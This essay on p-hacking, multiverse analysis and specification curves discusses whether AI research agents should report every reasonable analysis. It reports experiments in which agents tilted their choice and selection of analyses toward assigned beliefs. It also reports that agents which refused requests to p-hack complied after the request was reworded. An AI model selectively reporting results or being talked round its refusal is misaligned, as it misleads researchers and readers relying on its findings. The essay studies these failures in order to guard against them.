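# Multiverse analysis, specification curves and many-analysts designs as reporting requirements for research agents

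## Analytic flexibility and three designs that expose it

One dataset and one question usually allow many defensible analyses, and these can give conflicting results. The freedom to choose among them is called analytic flexibility, and readers cannot see it in a paper that reports a single analysis. Multiverse analysis, the specification curve and the many-analysts study all report a range of results, which shows how far a finding depends on the way someone analysed the data. Their present forms date from the 2010s, when psychologists and statisticians were trying to explain why so many published findings failed to hold up.

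The designs grew out of work on human researchers, but analytic flexibility is also a problem with research agents, which are AI systems that plan analyses or experiments, write and run the code, and report the result with little or no human help. An agent can run a thousand analyses of a small dataset in the time a person needs for a few, which makes it easier both to hunt for a flattering result and to report everything. Both effects motivate a reporting requirement, under which an agent would have to show every reasonable analysis, not only the one it picked.

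### P-values, false positives and p-hacking

A researcher testing whether a song or a hurricane's name has some effect usually starts from the null hypothesis that it has none. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the researcher calls a result statistically significant and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Many people misread the p-value as the probability that a result is due to chance. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), by the statistician Andrew Gelman and the human-development researcher Eric Loken, includes this misreading in its first paragraph, but the rest of the article relies on the correct idea that a p-value depends on what would have happened with other possible datasets.

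A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. If a researcher fixes one test in advance and the test's assumptions hold, a true null hypothesis produces a false positive 5% of the time. For k independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 14% for three tests and 51% for fourteen. P-hacking means trying analyses until one reaches significance and then reporting that one. It is a form of selective reporting, which means choosing what to report based on the results.

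Tests on the same data are correlated, so the formula for independent tests overstates the chance of a false positive. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured that chance by simulation in *False-Positive Psychology*. They drew 15,000 random samples with no true effect, starting from 20 observations in each of two conditions, and counted how often at least one of the analyses available to the researcher gave a p-value below 0.05.

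| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition after a failed test | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender or test its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and extra observations | 14.4% |
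| Outcome measure, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
| All four choices | 60.7% |

Even with a stricter threshold of 0.01, 21.5% of the samples gave a significant result when all four choices were open. Real studies have more than four such choices. Simmons and colleagues looked through roughly 30 psychology articles and found different rules for which reaction times were too slow to include. Some articles used a fixed limit, which ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, while others cut the slowest 2.5% or 10%.

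They also ran a demonstration with real participants. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, and then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 years against 21.5, p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, so the result is a false positive. Every statement in the short write-up was true, but it omitted details that the full version reports: there were 34 students and a third song, the students answered ten further questions, and the experimenters checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

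### The garden of forking paths

Simmons and colleagues attributed this to self-deception rather than fraud. In their view, researchers who face ambiguous choices and want a significant result convince themselves that the choice that produced one was right. Gelman and Loken (2013) went further in *The garden of forking paths*, arguing that a p-value can mean very little even if the researcher ran only one analysis and did not search for a significant result.

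They distinguish four procedures. Here y is the data, T is the test, and φ is the set of choices about exclusions, codings, control variables and comparisons.

- T(y): there is one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- T(y; φ): several tests are possible, and the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have chosen a different φ had the data looked different.
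- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. This is "fishing".

A p-value has its usual meaning only if the researcher would have run the same analysis on any other data that might have turned up. Researchers who are told that their analysis was too flexible take this as an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken are willing to believe them, but the reply does not rule out T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose analysis choices φ depend on the data y, so different data could have led to a different analysis.

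Two 2013 papers in the same psychology journal tested for effects of fertility using different comparisons. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink; they counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported that fertility shifted women's politics and religiosity; they compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy found an effect across all women, while Durante and her co-authors found opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. Each choice has some support in precedent or theory, but neither team had committed to its choices beforehand. Gelman and Loken suggest that if red shirts had been common in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have switched to the narrower comparison, which excludes those days, and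 felt that they were merely following the literature.

Analytic flexibility causes the most trouble in small, noisy studies of small effects. When effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, most reasonable analyses reach the same conclusion, as Gelman and Loken acknowledge.

Preregistration, or recording hypotheses and an analysis plan before seeing the data, is the usual way to make T(y; φ) believable. Gelman and Loken give the example of the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who had found that political extremists saw shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they collected a large new sample, with the protocol and analysis settled in advance. Their first estimate implied a 99% chance of a significant result, but they got p = 0.59. A preregistered plan still covers only one analysis, however, so it doesn't show what other reasonable analyses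 would have found.

### Multiverse analysis

A fork is an analytic decision with two or more defensible options. Forks are common because researchers can usually defend their choices on methodological grounds but seldom have a strong theoretical reason for them (Short et al., 2026, *Multicurious*). A specification is one complete path through the forks, and it yields one estimate. The multiverse is the set of all specifications judged reasonable for a question and a dataset, together with their results.

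Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis by reanalysing data from Durante and her co-authors. In the two original studies, of 275 and 502 women, fertility appeared to lower religiosity among single women and raise it among women in relationships, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.004 respectively. Steegen et al. first listed the choices involved in preparing the data. Where they could, they took the options for each choice from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so that the original team would find it hard to call them unreasonable.

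| Fork | Options in Study 1 | Options in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which cycle days count as high and low fertility | 5 | 5 |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 2 | 3 |
| Which women count as single | 3 | 3 |
| Whether to exclude irregular cycles, and by which measure | 3 | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the number of options for each choice gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations in Study 1 and 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 in Study 2. Some combinations are inconsistent, such as excluding women based on their reported cycle length while estimating the date of their next period from a cycle length computed another way. Removing the 60 inconsistent combinations in each study leaves 120 specifications in Study 1 and 210 in Study 2. Steegen et al. then ran the original statistical test on each resulting dataset.

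For religiosity in Study 1, 7 of the 120 specifications (about 6%) were significant, including the published one. This is close to the 5% expected on average if fertility had no effect. For religiosity in Study 2, 88 of 210 specifications (42%) were significant. Among the other outcomes in Study 2, 49% of specifications were significant for social attitudes, 46% for voting preference and 57% for campaign donations, compared with 8% for fiscal attitudes, where the original paper had claimed no effect.

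Steegen et al. also laid out the p-values from Study 2 in a grid, with a cell for each specification, to show which analytic choices mattered. The main one arose from a badly worded question, which let women describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" whether or not they were single. When the analysts counted these women as being in a relationship, the religiosity effect mostly disappeared. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the multiverses to 40 and 70 specifications. The results for voting and donations showed no such simple pattern.

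This multiverse was deliberately small, varying only the data preparation and holding the statistical model fixed. Steegen et al. note that one could also cross the data-processing choices with modelling choices, which would multiply the number of specifications again.

### The specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, built a similar idea around a chart. The researcher identifies the reasonable specifications (those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another), estimates them all and plots the results, and then runs one joint significance test on the whole set. According to the entry *Specification Curve Analysis* in FORRT's glossary of open-research terms, some methodologists distinguish the method from a multiverse analysis by its chart and formal test. In practice the two overlap heavily, and a specification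 curve can display the results of a multiverse analysis.

Their main example was a much-disputed 2014 paper which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five analytic choices: which storms to leave out, how to score the femininity of a name, which control variables to include, which type of regression to run, and whether to look for an overall effect of femininity or one that grows with the severity of the storm. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications. To make the results comparable, they expressed each as the number of additional deaths expected when a hurricane has a feminine rather than a masculine name.

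The chart has two panels that share a horizontal axis, and each position along that axis is one specification. The top panel shows each specification's estimate as a dot, ordered from smallest to largest, so the dots form a rising curve. The curve shows how widely the estimates vary, how many are above zero, and whether the published result is in the middle or at one end. In the hurricane case, the estimates ranged from about −1 to +12 deaths. Most were positive, as the original paper had predicted, but very few were statistically significant.

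The bottom panel has a row for every option at every fork, and marks below each estimate show which options produced it. If an option's marks are spread evenly along its row, the option hardly matters. If they bunch at one end, it pushes the estimate up or down. Negative estimates in the hurricane data, for example, required an unusual combination of options that included leaving out the year of the storm and using the logarithm of the damage in dollars. Twenty specifications had that combination. A chart of thousands of specifications is unreadable, so Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 from in between.

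The journal that published the hurricane paper also printed four critical letters, each with its own preferred analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that it could have printed nearly 1,700 letters, each with a specification that removes the effect, and 37 replies, each with one that keeps it.

Other fields had arrived at much the same idea independently. The economist Edward Leamer complained in 1983 that regression results depended on arbitrary choices by the researcher. He proposed trying every combination of control variables and trusting only a relationship that held in all of them. Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015) gave the name "vibration of effects" to the way an estimated association changes with the variables included in the model. Young and Holsteen (2017) offered sociologists a computational framework called multimodel analysis. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's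 Guide to the Multiverse*, group vibration of effects with multiverse analysis and the specification curve as versions of one approach.

### The many-analysts study

In all these methods, one team lists the options. A many-analysts study instead gives the same data and hypothesis to independent analysts or teams, and each decides how to test it.

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The organisers built a dataset of 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of four European countries and every referee they had met in their professional careers, which gave 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs. The organisers then recruited analysts through social media, blogs and word of mouth.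 Seventy-seven people expressed interest, and 61 analysts in 29 teams finished the project.

Each team analysed the data, reported its approach, received comments from other teams, and could then revise its analysis. An open discussion followed, and analysts who knew a given statistical technique well reviewed the work of the teams that had used it. The project took about 20 months. The final estimates differed a good deal. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect.

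*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* later tightened the protocol. It recommends that organisers set a minimum number of analysts and clear eligibility criteria before recruiting, and tell analysts at the outset what would get an analysis excluded.

The resulting set of analyses differs from a multiverse, which contains every consistent combination of the options that one team thought of, including combinations that nobody would have chosen as their main analysis. Each of the 29 teams supplied an analysis that it was prepared to defend as a whole, and some of these analyses would never have been listed by a single team. But two teams usually differ in many choices at once, so it is hard to tell which choice caused their results to diverge. In a multiverse, a researcher can change one option and hold the rest fixed. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*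 (2025), a tutorial, combines the two designs by asking a crowd of researchers for the options and then building a multiverse from them.

Teams may also get different results because they have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity an analyst wants to estimate. If one team compares all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned players, and another compares only players in the same position on the field, both can be right and still report different numbers.

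### The same forks for a research agent

A research agent given the dataset of Durante and her co-authors and asked whether fertility affects religiosity must make the same five choices before it can run a test. Its code cannot run until "single" and "high fertility" are defined, and working faster does not remove the ambiguity in the questionnaire.

An agent's result can depend on the data in the way Gelman and Loken describe even if the agent doesn't try hundreds of specifications. Agents commonly run some code, read the output, and then write the next piece of code. If the output of an early step influences which women the agent excludes later, the procedure is T(y; φ(y)), even if the agent fits only one final model.

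Machine learning experiments have forks too. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new training method produces a better image classifier than an old one. It must decide which images to use for training and which to hold back for testing (the data split). It must choose a metric, such as the share of images classified correctly or a score that gives more weight to rare categories. It must also set a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines things like the model's initial state and the order of the training images. Five splits, three metrics and ten seeds make 150 specifications. The agent can score a trained model on all three metrics with little extra computation, but it must train both classifiers afresh for each of the 50 pairs of split and seed, which takes 100 training runs.

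Among these forks, the choice of seed is arbitrary, so differences between seeds are noise, and an agent should run several and report the average and the spread. Reporting only the best seed is p-hacking. The choice of metric is closer to a choice of estimand. A classifier may be better overall and worse on rare categories without the two results contradicting each other.

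## The case for requiring agents to report every reasonable analysis

Supporters of a reporting requirement point out that defensible analyses have become plentiful. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) argues that the main problem with automated analyses is that so many of them are sound and still reach different conclusions. Anyone who wants a particular answer can run an agent until a sound analysis produces it, then publish only that analysis. Bertran and colleagues worry most about results that inform policy, regulation or public health guidelines.

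Sharing code and data does not solve this, because someone who reruns the code behind the best of 100 analyses gets the same result and learns nothing about the other 99. Bertran and colleagues therefore propose that multiverse-style reporting, such as a specification curve, should accompany any analysis an AI system produces, and that researchers should disclose the exact prompts they used, "on par with code and data". They would apply both norms to people who work with an AI coding assistant as well as to fully autonomous agents.

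A researcher who hands an analysis to an agent might not know what the agent did, or what it decided not to do, and so may know little more than the paper's readers. The political scientist Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, calls tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "ripe for p-hacking of the worst form". He suspects that their interpretations depend on how the user words the prompt, though he admits that this is a hunch.

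*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the skill to use good methods from the integrity to follow the evidence when something pushes the analyst towards another answer. Reliable analysis needs both. A reader can judge much of the skill from a finished report, but to judge integrity they usually need to know what else the analyst tried.

### An experiment with opposed beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief is enough to change what an agent reports. They picked four questions on which researchers disagree and wrote two opposed personas for each, which are short descriptions of who the agent is supposed to be. They put the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

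| Question | Data | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | International survey, about 152,000 respondents, 1985–2016 | Against and for immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | US health survey of adults, 2013–2023 | Against and for coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | Survey of about 51,000 US high school students, 2019–2023 | Believer and sceptic |
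| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 participants in a microbiome project | Believer and sceptic |

Miao and colleagues gave both personas in a pair the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither persona included an instruction to look for a particular result. They also kept the data, question, model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code) and amount of work the same.

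Each agent worked through ten rounds and fitted ten specifications in each, varying such things as the outcome, the countries and years included, the control variables and the type of regression. It could review all its earlier results before designing the next ten. After the last round, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. With 20 agents for each persona on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports.

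Agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raises support for the welfare state, while those with the anti-immigration persona tended to report that it lowers support. Their average estimates were 0.020 apart, meaning that the two groups differed by two percentage points on how much support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. Human teams with opposed views had earlier analysed the same survey and differed by 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72% of the human gap.

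The agents diverged much further in statistical significance. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. The two groups of agents were 5.7 apart on this scale, while the two groups of human teams were 0.6 apart.

Agents given opposed personas also produced different reports on the other three questions. For immigration, the gap was similar when Miao and colleagues switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when they fixed the estimand in advance. The second result rules out one innocent explanation, that the two groups were answering slightly different questions.

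They also ran the agents on data in which the immigration figures had been shuffled among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year. Shuffling breaks any real link between immigration and attitudes but leaves the rest of the data intact. The two groups still reached opposed conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Any association left in such data is a coincidence, so the agents must have created this gap through their choice of analysis. The gap on the real data was two and a half times as large, perhaps because real relationships between the variables make results vary more between specifications.

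### Exploration and selection

Because the agents saved every specification they fitted, Miao and colleagues could see when the two groups' estimates diverged. They attribute the change in the gap between the groups' average estimates over rounds 1 to 10 to exploration, meaning that the agents came to try different kinds of analysis. They attribute the difference between the round 10 gap and the gap in the final reports to selection, meaning that the agents picked final results that suited their personas better than the average specification of round 10 did.

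In round 1 the gap was close to zero on all four questions. It widened steadily over the ten rounds and again at the final choice. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

The immigration data show how exploration worked. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (net migration over a period). With other choices held equal, the odds of a positive estimate were about a ninth as high for specifications that used stocks and about five times as high for those that used flows. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for agents with the favourable persona as for those with the hostile persona. Across all options, the more positive an option's average result, the more the favourable agents used it relative to the hostile ones (rank correlation 0.72).

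The agents' notes show how one result led to the next choice. Two agents with opposed personas got nearly the same small negative estimates from a simple regression. The hostile agent recorded them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The favourable agent attributed them to differences between countries and decided to add country fixed effects, which absorb whatever is stable about each country. Adding them is reasonable, and on average it made a positive estimate slightly less likely, so the agent was hardly choosing an option it knew would help. But it looked for a problem only after seeing an estimate that didn't fit its persona. This is Gelman and Loken's T(y; φ(y)), in which the choice of analysis depends on the data.

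A reporting requirement has to cover reasonable analyses that the agent never tried, because the agents' exploration was tilted as well as their selection. Making each agent publish its 100 specifications would be enough only if the tilt came from selection alone. A favourable agent's complete list would contain too many flow measures and would mislead a reader who took it for the whole multiverse. Miao and colleagues propose pooling the specifications of agents with opposed and neutral personas and computing an m-value, the probability that another analysis path on the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

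Miao and colleagues describe the treatment as only a stated belief, but the immigration personas also told the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible and important. Every round opened with an instruction to recall their perspective. Few real users would repeat their politics to an agent ten times, so the size of the gap is better evidence of what agents can be led to do than of what they do in ordinary use.

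### What reviewers can detect

Reviewers seem unable to spot selected analyses reliably, which strengthens the case for a new rule. Miao and colleagues gave each of the 160 reported analyses to an AI reviewer, a Codex agent running GPT-5.4. The reviewer read a structured summary about as detailed as a typical publication and judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The reviewer passed 137 analyses (86%), and pass rates for opposed personas did not differ significantly. All the gaps described above come from those 137 analyses.

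Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the analyses by the same standard, with three reviewers for each analysis. They did not know which persona the analysis came from, or that an AI agent had produced it. Thirty-one of the 40 analyses (78%) received a pass from at least two of their three reviewers.

These pass rates slightly overstate the quality of the agents' own work, because another agent had checked each analysis for major errors before the AI review and repaired its standard errors or significance tests where necessary. Agreement among the human reviewers was also low, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, while a reviewer that passed everything would have matched it on 31. So the reviews are weak evidence that any particular analysis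 was sound.

They are better evidence for the point that supporters of a requirement care about, which is that reviewers can't detect selective reporting from the reported specification alone. Reviewers who saw only that specification passed most of the analyses on both sides of each question, and they had no way to tell that each was one choice out of 100. More careful reviewing would catch more errors but would not reveal the other 99 results.

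### How much steering it takes

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using eight prompts and the data of four published papers. Those papers had found no effect, so an agent that reported a strong one would probably have had to search for it. When the prompt demanded significant results outright, both agents refused and called the request misconduct, but both complied when the researchers reworded it.

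The prompts that inflated the estimates were thus explicit attempts to get around the refusal. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of the study, neutral instructions and hints about the expected direction shifted the estimates only modestly. In their own experiment, Bertran and colleagues similarly found that describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference, while telling agents to look for support made a large one.

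This seems to conflict with the belief experiment, where nobody asked for a result and the reports still diverged. The number of rounds may explain the difference. Miao and colleagues' agents also gave nearly identical results in round 1, and diverged only as they read their own output and tried again. A single analysis in response to a slanted question may therefore be fairly safe, while a long session with the same slant may not be. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied both the number of rounds and the wording of the request. If it is right, users can bias an agent without asking for anything improper, and the bias will not be evident from the prompt alone.

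Disclosure of prompts would still help in the cases Asher and colleagues studied. An agent's refusal is a poor safeguard if the user can avoid it by rewording the request, but a reader who can see the reworded request will recognise what the user wanted.

### Evidence that agents do not chase good results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed agents that had not been assigned a belief. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing credit to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

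The agents proposed promising hypotheses and then rejected them using small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, even though that goal might have tempted them to hunt for a positive finding. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They left more than half of the model credit unspent, so lack of money did not stop them from searching for a more attractive result. The original authors rejected both papers.

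Supporters of a requirement have to take this evidence seriously, because it suggests that an agent without a slanted prompt may not favor positive results, in which case the danger comes mostly from users. The evidence is thin, though, with two research questions and one repeat run on a different model that ended in similar failures. Negative results are also subject to analytic flexibility. The agents presented negative results as substantive findings even though the studies were too small to detect a realistic effect. The choice of dataset is an analytic choice like any other, and a report that covered several datasets would have shown how much the negative conclusions depended on it.

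Kirgis and colleagues also describe selective reporting of whole papers. A developer can submit many AI-generated papers to a conference, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. An acceptance is then weak evidence that the system reliably produces good research, and a multiverse analysis in the accepted paper would not reveal the rejected ones.

### What an agent would have to submit

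Neither Bertran and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues set out a form for agents to fill in. A submission that met the norm and also kept the record that Miao and colleagues recommend would contain roughly the following:

- the research question, the estimand, and every fork with its options, including the agent's reason for treating each option as reasonable and any combinations it ruled out;
- a table with one row per specification, giving the choice at every fork, the estimate, its standard error, the p-value and the number of observations;
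- a specification curve drawn from that table, with the main finding marked and the reason for choosing it;
- the analyses that the agent ran and then discarded, with its reasons;
- every prompt, including the system prompt and the user's follow-up messages, and the versions of the model and of the software that ran it;
- the data and the code for all the specifications, rather than for the main finding alone.

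For the fertility study that Steegen et al. reanalysed, the table on religiosity in Study 1 would have 120 rows. A reader could see that only seven of them, including the published result, were significant.

Much of this material already exists when an agent finishes its work. Human researchers rarely record every specification they consider and drop, which is one reason it would be unreasonable to require such a record from them. An agent can save its code and results as it works, and the agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment did so after every round. The missing branches have also become easier to add. In the blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher describes giving Claude Code the data files from one of her own papers and asking it to reproduce the results and extend them with a multiverse analysis. She also asks what anyone is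 supposed to conclude from the result.

Bertran and colleagues argue that besides catching selective reporting, agents can find out which details a published method leaves open. They gave agents the documented specification of one of the 29 human teams in the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details the team had left unstated hardly mattered. Where the estimates scatter, researchers know which choices they need to specify.

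Agents told to report every reasonable analysis may still not do so. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues observed ignored explicit rules about how long to spend on exploration, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Somebody would have to check the submission, and conference reviewers are not expected to check that thoroughly. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

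Bertran and colleagues offer their proposal as a norm and do not say who should enforce it. If disclosure is voluntary, a researcher who publishes the whole multiverse exposes every specification that failed, while a rival who publishes one favourable path looks more certain. This disadvantage is the main reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone who submits to the same journal or conference.

The idea of such a rule predates research agents. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons and colleagues proposed that journals require authors to list all the variables they collected and all the conditions they ran. Authors who excluded observations would also have to report the results with those observations included, and authors who adjusted for a covariate would have to report the results without it. Under each of these last two rules, authors would report both options for a single analytic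 choice. A requirement for agents would extend this to every choice and to combinations of choices.

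## The case against making such reports mandatory

Most critics of a reporting requirement approve of multiverse analysis itself. Gelman helped introduce the method, and in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* he, Rohrer and Hullman call it a helpful reminder that any analysis could have gone differently, but urge people not to take it too seriously. The critics doubt that a full set of specifications proves as much as it seems to, and they worry about how authors and reviewers will respond once a journal or conference requires one.

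### Reanalysis without new evidence

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, compare data analysis with programming, where agents have done well. A coding agent can run each program against tests and rule out the ones that fail. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset can change the exclusions, the control variables or the type of regression, but every version produces an estimate, and no new measurement shows which version is right. Fa and Culjak conclude that more analysis usually adds plausible explanations, and that only experiments, controls and replications can eliminate them. In empirical sciences, they would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

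On this view, a thousand specifications are not a thousand pieces of evidence, because they all use the same participants and questionnaire and therefore share the same errors.

To show how easily agents produce conflicting results, Fa and Culjak gave two of them data from a US national health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no association. The first reported that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

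This demonstration is weaker than it looks. The prompts specified much of each analysis. The first agent had to use the survey's weights and adjust for a long list of background variables, while the second had to ignore the survey design in its main model and adjust for little more than age and sex. The estimates also hardly conflict. The second agent's 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with its data) runs from −0.050 to +0.060 per 10 nmol/L, which includes the first agent's estimate. A table with both estimates in the same units would have made this obvious, so the example also supports fuller reporting.

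### A confounder that biases every specification

A confounder illustrates the critics' point better. It is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates an association between them. Fa and Culjak cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that causal conclusions from observational data depend on assumptions that those data cannot test. The following example uses their setting with invented numbers.

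Suppose that vitamin D has no effect on depression. Time outdoors raises vitamin D, because skin makes it in sunlight, and also improves people's mood. The dataset has no record of time outdoors. Let U be time outdoors, measured in standard deviations from the average, D the vitamin D level and Y the depression score:

- D = 60 + 6U + other influences
- Y = 3 − 0.3U + other influences

If the variance of D is 400, a regression of Y on D gives a slope of

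Cov(D, Y) / Var(D) = (6 × −0.3) / 400 = −0.0045

That is −0.045 points per 10 nmol/L, the same as the first agent's estimate, although the true effect is zero.

Now suppose the agent has to decide separately whether to control for age, income and ethnicity. Each affects vitamin D but is unrelated to time outdoors, to depression and to the other two. Age accounts for 40 units of the variance in vitamin D, income for 60 and ethnicity for 100. Controlling for any one of them subtracts its share from the denominator and doesn't change the numerator.

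| Control variables | Remaining variance of vitamin D | Estimate per 10 nmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | −0.045 |
| Age | 360 | −0.050 |
| Income | 340 | −0.053 |
| Ethnicity | 300 | −0.060 |
| Age and income | 300 | −0.060 |
| Age and ethnicity | 260 | −0.069 |
| Income and ethnicity | 240 | −0.075 |
| All three | 200 | −0.090 |

All eight estimates are negative. With 20,000 participants and a standard deviation of 4 points in the depression score, the expected Z-statistics run from −3.2 to −4.5, so all eight would usually be significant. The specification curve would look robust even though every estimate on it was wrong. More participants would only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values. The specification with the most controls, which a reviewer might trust most, is the most biased, because the controls remove harmless variation in vitamin D and leave the part that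 comes from time outdoors.

A trial that gave vitamin D supplements to a random half of the participants would expose the error, because random assignment is unrelated to time outdoors. A record of time outdoors would also expose it, because any specification that controlled for it would give an estimate near zero. Poldrack's *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* gives a real example in which the data include the confounder. Across all the penguins in a dataset, longer bills are shallower, but within each species longer bills are deeper. In his multiverse, the sign of the association flips when the model accounts for species.

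Defenders reply that a multiverse is meant to show how sensitive a result is to analytic choices, not that the result is true. Bertran and colleagues propose it as a transparency norm, and Short et al. describe it as a way to question the analysis pipeline as well as report its results. The defenders are right, because a single preregistered regression on the same data would have the same bias, so the confounder is no reason to leave out the other seven estimates. Reanalysis can also discredit a claim without new data, as it did with the religiosity result in the first fertility study. Fa and Culjak themselves want agents, before designing experiments, to check whether a conclusion is an artefact of an arbitrary analytic choice, which is what a multiverse does.

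The confounder example does refute the stronger claim that agreement between specifications makes a finding credible. Supporters' wording sometimes suggests that claim. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) say in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that multiverse analysis can "strengthen the robustness" of findings, but the analysis can only measure how robust a finding already is.

Fa and Culjak's objection is weaker in machine learning, where an agent can get new measurements by retraining a model or collecting new test examples. Even there, all the runs can share a fault. For example, if some test examples were in the training data, every seed will give an inflated score.

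### Burden and false assurance

Even if a multiverse is presented only as a test of sensitivity, readers may conclude more from it. Rohrer and colleagues warn that the sheer number of analyses can be persuasive and create a false sense of certainty. Criticising one analysis properly takes some effort, and criticising hundreds may be impossible, because each can have its own faults. To find the fault in the vitamin D example, a reader would have to think of a variable that appears nowhere in the table.

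Readers also tend to mistake the share of specifications that support a claim for the probability that the claim is true. Specifications are not random draws from a population, and an analyst can change the share by adding near-duplicates. These reports can also make a finding look less robust than it is. Del Giudice and Gangestad warn of a "black hole" in which badly chosen specifications hide a real effect, and Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) attribute much of the spread in the red-card study to teams that were estimating different things.

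An agent may make this mistake for the reader when it summarises the results. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, one of Rohrer's co-authors, describes a multiverse that Claude Code built with little advice from her. Claude Code summarised the results by how often they were significant, which theorists of the method advise against.

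Mandatory reports would also give reviewers much more to read. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres which implies that, now that AI has made analyses so easy to run, economics papers would need about 7,000 robustness checks instead of the usual 50 or so to keep the false discovery rate from rising. Reviewers are already overloaded. Hullman's *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (June 2026) mentions reports that submissions to ACL, a conference on language processing, rose from about 10,000 in the previous round to more than 17,000 in the latest. Reviewers also seem to ignore preregistrations, which are much shorter. In a 2023 analysis of 201 articles from PLOS journals, only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration.

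Defenders can answer that nobody has to read every row of the table. It can sit in a supplement, where one sceptical reader can find the specification under which the result no longer holds, and software can filter it to the analyses a reader accepts. Rohrer and colleagues compare the multiverse to the textbook standard error of a percentage, which ignores nonresponse and measurement error but is still a useful baseline. They also point out that the alternative used to be a single analysis whose p-value everyone took at face value.

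This deals with most of the reading burden, though someone still has to check that the table isn't misleading. It does much less about false assurance, since a reader who is impressed that eight estimates agree won't become more doubtful by seeing all eight. A requirement could help by making agents list the assumptions that all their specifications share. In the example, one such assumption is that no unrecorded variable affects both vitamin D and mood, and a reader who saw it listed might think of time outdoors, which could affect both.

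### Checks that turn into filters

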